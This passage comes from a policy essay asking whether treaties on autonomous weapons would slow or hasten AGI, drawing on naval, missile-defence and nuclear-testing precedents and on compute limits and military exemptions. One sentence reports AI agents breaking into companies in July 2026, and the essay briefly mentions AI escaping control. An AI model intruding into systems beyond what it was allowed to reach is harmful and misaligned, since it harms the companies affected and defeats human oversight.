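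In each pair, the later treaty also addressed a problem similar to the earlier one's. Cluster bombs leave unexploded bomblets that kill civilians much as landmines do, whereas AGI has little in common with a drone that attacks radars. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* gives a reason to expect that the precedent won't extend beyond weapons. It groups autonomous weapons with nuclear fission and spaceflight as technologies with physical effects. It argues that leaders feel less urgency about controlling information technologies because the harm is intangible and the uses are ambiguous, particularly if controls mean giving up a national advantage. AGI may seem less abstract to leaders if AI agents keep breaking into companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

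Time may be a bigger obstacle. Brazil's ambassador told the Geneva conference that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", CNA reported. The CCW's members agreed to take up autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. If the current talks produce a treaty in 2028, it will have taken 15 years. A treaty on AGI would then arrive in 2032 if it followed as quickly as START I followed the agreement on intermediate-range missiles, or in 2049 if it took as long as the chemical weapons treaty took to follow the biological weapons treaty. If the leading laboratories are as close to automating AI research as their employees suggested in July 2026, even 2032 may be too late.

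A weapons agreement would be a more believable precedent for limiting AGI if a major military power accepted a limit on autonomous weapons that put it at some disadvantage, and kept to it during a crisis. It would also be more believable if diplomats working on AGI borrowed definitions or inspection methods from a weapons agreement. Researchers could test the idea by telling a random half of a group of officials about a hypothetical weapons treaty between the United States and China, then asking the whole group how feasible a pause on AGI would be. The answers would not show what the officials' governments would do, but if hearing about the treaty made no difference to them, that would be a reason to doubt the precedent.

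So far, wider talks on AI seem to have influenced weapons rules, rather than the reverse. The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions came out of their governments' broader talks on trade and AI, not 13 years of meetings in Geneva. If this continues, agreements about general AI may become the precedent for rules on autonomous weapons.

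## How weapons rules might leave AGI untouched or speed it up

Countries tend to sign arms-control agreements that spare the projects they value most. Tomasik quotes a 1986 finding by Ted Greenwood, a political scientist who had studied the development of missiles with several warheads, that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Greenwood allowed one possible exception, which was that the SALT II treaty of 1979 may have held back some Soviet programmes by limiting the number of separately aimed warheads on existing missiles.

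If the finding holds for AI, the United States will accept only rules on autonomous weapons that don't restrict general-purpose models. But the finding is hard to disprove, because whenever a government gives up a weapon, a sceptic can say the government never really wanted it.

Biological weapons are a poor counterexample, because the United States had given them up before it signed the 1972 convention and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them.

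Missile defence is a better test. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites each for interceptors that could shoot down long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one. They also promised not to develop or test interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. President Nixon had proposed a dozen sites in 1969, so the treaty cut back an American plan. But the Senate had approved the first stage only on a tie-breaking vote, and many scientists doubted that the radars could tell warheads from decoys. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

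The treaty mattered more in the 1980s. President Reagan wanted a defence in space, and his officials argued that the treaty allowed them to test new kinds of interceptor. Congress disagreed and refused to pay for tests that broke the stricter reading. For several years the treaty helped to block experiments that the president wanted, although Greenwood could have replied that the restraint still came from within the United States. In 2002 the United States left the treaty and soon began installing interceptors in Alaska. CNAS counts the treaty as at least a temporary success. It lasted thirty years, and people who want more time before AGI would welcome a limit that lasted that long.

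A treaty can also work when no one yet wants the weapon very much. The treaties on outer space and the seabed banned nuclear weapons from places where no country planned to put them. Even so, Scoville (1977) credited them with ending many design studies, including "fanciful schemes" that aerospace groups were proposing in the mid-1960s. AGI is well past that stage, since several of the world's richest companies are already trying to build it.

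### What armies did instead

Even a rule that works may move money and engineers to something the rule does not cover. Three cases are often cited as examples, but in each, work on the new technology began before the old one was restricted.

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred the German army from having heavy artillery. According to the usual account (e.g. PBS's *Ground War*), the army turned to rockets because the treaty did not restrict them. Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket programme, recalled in *The German V-2* (1963) that Germany was looking for a superior weapon that the treaty did not prohibit. The historian Michael Neufeld disagrees. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), he says that the treaty greatly hampered the army, which took an interest in exotic weapons, but that the omission of rockets made no difference. Germany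 was secretly training with forbidden tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union at the time, so it might well have ignored a ban on rockets too.

The dates also count against the usual account, because nearly all the money came after the Treaty of Versailles had stopped restraining Germany. The army began looking into rockets in 1929, but on a small scale. Hitler publicly rejected the treaty's limits in March 1935. Dornberger set the requirements for what became the V-2 a year later, asking for a rocket with twice the range of Germany's best long-range gun and a hundred times the explosive. The research centre at Peenemünde opened in 1937 with about 300 people and employed almost 17,000 by 1943.

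Dornberger thought the time was right for rocketry because engineers now had cheap light metals, usable oxidisers and accurate electronics. Inventors in several countries were building or designing rockets, but they lacked a rich sponsor. The Versailles treaty may have helped rocketry find one a few years early. That could still matter, because Neufeld thinks the V-2, although it failed as a weapon, brought long-range missiles and space launchers forward by as much as a decade.

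Aircraft carriers are a similar case. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and scrap some. According to the foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the political scientist Hedley Bull later argued that these limits stimulated work on carriers and submarines. He warned American and Soviet negotiators that limiting only long-range nuclear missiles could likewise stimulate work on other weapons.

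The treaty made two large American carriers easier to build. It let countries convert unfinished warships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons (Naval Gazing, 2018), and the US Navy had cheap hulls available from battlecruisers it could no longer complete. It turned two of them into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. But the navy had begun to consider such conversions early in 1921, months before the conference opened, according to History of War's *Lexington class battlecruisers*. Drawings catalogued by Shipscribe show that in September 1921 it was also planning a new carrier of 39,000 tons, which the treaty ruled out by capping new carriers at 27,000 tons.

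In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), the historian John Kuehn argues that American admirals were already paying attention to air power before the Washington Naval Treaty. Carriers were coming anyway. He finds a clearer effect in the treaty's restriction on new fortifications in the Pacific. The navy still had to plan for a war with Japan, so it designed a fleet that could fight without bases on land and developed floating dry docks to repair ships far from home.

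The end of nuclear testing did the same for weapons scientists. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and in 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, though the Senate later voted against ratifying it. Before the moratorium, scientists could correct a rough computer model of a warhead by exploding a real one underground. Afterwards they needed models good enough to trust without a test.

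The Department of Energy, which maintains American warheads, responded in the mid-1990s with the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative. The department wanted to simulate an entire nuclear explosion in three dimensions, and expected to need a computer capable of 100 trillion calculations a second. The programme's first big machine, ASCI Red, linked thousands of ordinary Intel processors and passed one trillion calculations a second in December 1996. Within a decade its successors were about a hundred times faster.

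Weapons scientists would have bought faster computers even if testing had continued. They had run calculations for the hydrogen bomb on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1945. But the ban made simulation more urgent and gave the laboratories bargaining power. President Clinton's conditions for American support of the treaty included a programme to maintain the warheads without testing. The restriction did more to cause the shift here than in the other two cases, and part of the new spending was meant to get the restriction accepted.

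It is also the case closest to AGI, because the money went into general-purpose computing. In 2017 the Department of Energy awarded six companies, including Nvidia, $258 million over three years to develop technology for the next generation of supercomputers, which would serve both weapons laboratories and civilian science. Developers later trained many frontier models on Nvidia's chips, but the award probably had little effect on those chips. Divided equally, it came to about $14 million a year for each company, roughly 1% of Nvidia's research spending at the time.

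For someone worried about how soon AGI arrives, a treaty that speeds it up does harm even if AGI was coming anyway, though historians can find it reassuring when a treaty only hastened a technology that was already on its way.

### From autonomous weapons to decision support

A rule that requires a human decision creates a bottleneck. Suppose an army's drones can find 600 possible targets an hour, and an officer needs three minutes to examine each one properly. The army would need 30 officers to keep up. If software gathers and summarises the evidence and flags anything doubtful, so that each review takes one minute, ten officers are enough. The rule has made that software more valuable, just as the end of nuclear testing made simulation more valuable.

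The software is also more likely than the drone to use a general-purpose model. A drone needs a small program that recognises vehicles, but an officer reviewing a target may need to compare a video with an intercepted message, last week's reports and the location of a nearby hospital. Language models are good at combining such material. The rules discussed in Geneva would not cover this software.

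A rule that cuts spending on one kind of weapon can raise military demand for general-purpose models, even if only a small part of the savings moves to other military AI. Suppose 2% of an army's spending on autonomous drones goes to general-purpose models, compared with 20% of its spending on decision support. If a rule cuts drone spending by $100 million, spending on general-purpose models falls by $2 million. If the army then moves more than $10 million of the savings into decision support, its total spending on those models rises.

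| Share of the $100 million moved to decision support | Change in spending on general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| None | −$2 million |
| 10% | No change |
| 50% | +$8 million |
| All | +$18 million |

The percentages are invented, but the break-even point depends only on their ratio. If decision support relied on general-purpose models five times as heavily as drones do, the army would have to move a fifth of the money to reach that point.

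However, the army might spend its savings on things that would not advance AGI. Decision-support software can't help a drone that has lost contact with its operator. An army that cannot let the drone finish the attack alone may instead buy radios that are harder to jam, or drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which both sides in Ukraine have used. It could also buy more artillery shells.

Limits on narrow systems could also make general ones more attractive. Suppose lawyers and engineers have to review a drone's targeting program every time someone retrains it, while the army can update the language model at headquarters without a weapons review. A procurement officer who wants results this year then has a reason to choose the language model. Engineers who would have worked on the drone may also take jobs at companies that build frontier models. Regulators could reduce this incentive by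 reviewing any software that contributes to a decision to use force, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose.

The best reply to this argument is that the American and Chinese armed forces are already adopting general-purpose models without any treaty on autonomous weapons. A rule could add to this shift, but the amounts are tiny beside commercial spending. Even if an army moved $1 billion from drones to decision support, the percentages above imply only $180 million more for general-purpose models, which is less than the four biggest technology companies spent every five hours in 2025.

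Displacement is therefore a reason to doubt that weapons rules would slow AGI by cutting military demand, but not a strong reason to fear that they would speed it up noticeably. That fear would be better founded if governments paid for agreement as Clinton did. An army might accept limits on its drones in return for a large national programme of military computing, which could be big enough to speed up AGI noticeably.

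### When only the cautious comply

A treaty restrains only the countries that join and follow it, and these are likely to be the ones that were already most careful. CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban is hardly successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

Historians disagree about how much the Washington treaty hurt the countries that respected it. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer blame the naval limits for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s, when Japan was preparing to leave the system. Kuehn takes almost the opposite view in *Agents of Innovation*. In a review of the book, Pearlman (2010) writes that the treaty froze the building of battleships "and yet made the U.S. Navy stronger by 1941". The limits could have had both effects if they led the navy to make better plans but left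 it with too few ships when the war came.

A country that alone complied with rules on autonomous weapons might lose drones to jamming that its enemy's drones could survive. This military disadvantage would not by itself change who was ahead in AGI, but the country's leaders might decide to make up for weaker drones with better general AI, or conclude that agreements on AI are naive. Either reaction would make a later limit on AGI harder to reach.

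Companies face a similar problem. When Google let its Project Maven contract lapse, other contractors took over the work, and when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's restrictions, OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. Refusing did not slow the technology in either case, but it meant that a less cautious company advised the Pentagon on what its models could safely do.

Selective compliance would do more damage under a rule on AGI itself. In the 2013 racing model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 can maintain a safety level of 0.2. If only the leader obeys a rule and loses half its lead as a result, its safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. A rule that binds both teams equally leaves the lead unchanged.

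### Do the two efforts compete?

Campaigners and diplomats who work on autonomous weapons could work on AGI rules instead. For someone who cares only about AGI, work on weapons rules is therefore justified only if it does more to slow AGI than the same people could do directly. In the earlier illustration, a weapons treaty that raised the chance of a five-year pause by two percentage points delayed AGI by 36 days on average. If the same effort spent on AGI rules would have raised the chance by three points, the average delay would have been 55 days, so choosing the treaty would have made the delay 18 or 19 days shorter.

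Researchers have plenty of work to do on advanced AI directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions on how governments could respond to it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of the current course. Many AI researchers think the danger is much smaller, but they would need answers to many of the same questions if governments ever wanted to slow AI development.

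Efforts to regulate military AI and AGI draw on somewhat different people. The delegates in Geneva are mostly arms-control diplomats and specialists in the laws of war, and few of them could design a way to inspect a data centre. The two efforts may compete more for ministers' attention. A minister who has just signed a treaty on autonomous weapons may feel that the government has dealt with dangerous AI, even though the treaty doesn't cover frontier models. This seems a more serious risk than a shortage of diplomats, though nobody has tested it.

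The argument that regulating military AI and slowing AGI help each other rests partly on precedent. CNAS finds that successful rules often build on earlier ones, and not always logically. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bars soldiers from using it on enemy troops. If precedent matters that much, a rule about killing by machines might influence how governments think about AGI, even though the two technologies have little in common.

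Weapons talks also involve defence ministries, which civilian talks on AI usually leave out. These ministries are the most likely to demand an exemption from any rule on general AI, but they might demand a narrower one if they had already agreed on what to show each other about autonomous weapons. The new dialogue between the United States and China covers AI in general, so officials there could discuss both autonomous weapons and general AI.

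### Rules aimed at general AI

A government that wants to slow AGI could regulate the development of general-purpose models directly. The main proposals are to limit the computation developers use in training, inspect large data centres, and agree on a pause that begins when some condition is met.

| Rule | What it requires | How inspectors could check | What happens if armies are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
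| Limit on training compute | No developer trains a model with more than a set number of calculations | Track chips and compare training records with what the chips could have done | A military site can train a larger model |
| Inspected data centres | Owners declare large sites and admit inspectors | Chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and visits | Developers can move work to closed sites |
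| Conditional pause | Developers stop once models reach an agreed capability | Tests of unreleased models, as well as the checks above | Armies carry on when companies stop |

A limit on compute is the easiest to express as a number. An advanced AI chip of the kind companies used in 2023 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. A data centre with 10,000 of them could therefore do

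10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ calculations a day

and would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long they have been running, can work out the largest model it could have trained without seeing any of its code.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would describe the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the recorded results. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could collect enough unregistered chips for a secret run. The proposal depends on chips recording their work in this way, which they do not yet do, and on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips.

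A fixed limit on computation also gets weaker over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations permits a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the limit was set. To hold capability steady, governments would have to halve the limit each year. They would also have to decide how to count the extra computation a finished model uses when it runs longer to answer a question.

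Inspecting data centres raises a secrecy problem that has helped end other negotiations. In the late Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, partly because ordinary satellites could double as weapons and inspections would have exposed military secrets. A single data centre may hold a bank's records, a company's unreleased model and an intelligence agency's software. Inspectors might manage with chip counts and electricity readings, from which they could estimate how much computing was done but learn little about its purpose.

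A conditional pause would let companies continue until they reached a danger point, such as a model that could do most AI research by itself. This is easier to accept now but would be harder to enforce later, because inspectors would have to test models before release and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the threshold was still some way off. Barnett and Scher want governments to first build the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop development, which they call an "Off Switch". They call the worldwide moratorium that could follow a "Halt". They warn that a halt might have to last decades, and they leave open which computers inspectors would need to watch once it began. They also argue that people who doubt that AI will escape control should still want the switch, because it could help against terrorists.

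### The military exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the best-known threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid training models above the threshold, so it slows development only as much as these duties do.

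The Act also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the duties still apply to a general-purpose model that a company sells to businesses in Europe, even if an army uses it too. But a system that a defence ministry commissions for itself falls outside the Act.

Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence, and the UN's scientific panel on AI, set up in 2025, deals only with non-military uses. California's 2025 law on frontier models has no general exemption for military models, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. By contrast, Barnett and Scher define their halt as a moratorium on all frontier AI, without distinguishing companies from armies.

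A military that trained its own general-purpose model could escape both weapons rules and laws on general AI, because the Geneva talks on weapons do not cover the training of models and much of the law on general AI does not apply to armies. This gap matters little for now, because armies mostly buy models that companies have already trained for civilian customers. It would matter a great deal if governments strictly limited those companies. A laboratory that could no longer train a larger model for the public could offer to train one for the defence ministry, and the limit would push the most advanced research into secret military programmes. Barnett and Scher consider a race led by the American government one of the most dangerous ways to develop AI, with a high risk of both war and loss of control.

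Exempting militaries would also make rivals less willing to pause. In the moratorium model, two evenly matched states often pause only if each expects the other to, and neither could expect that if the other's military were free to continue.

Governments could instead exempt military uses of AI while limiting all training runs, including military ones. An army could keep its targeting software and intelligence reports secret as long as every model it used came from a training run within the limit. Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must first make an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and keep the agency informed of how much material is involved. The same approach to AI would require armies to declare their large data centres and let inspectors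 count the chips, even if nobody outside could see what the chips were doing. That would be a much smaller concession than opening their weapons to inspection, but defence ministries have not yet offered it.
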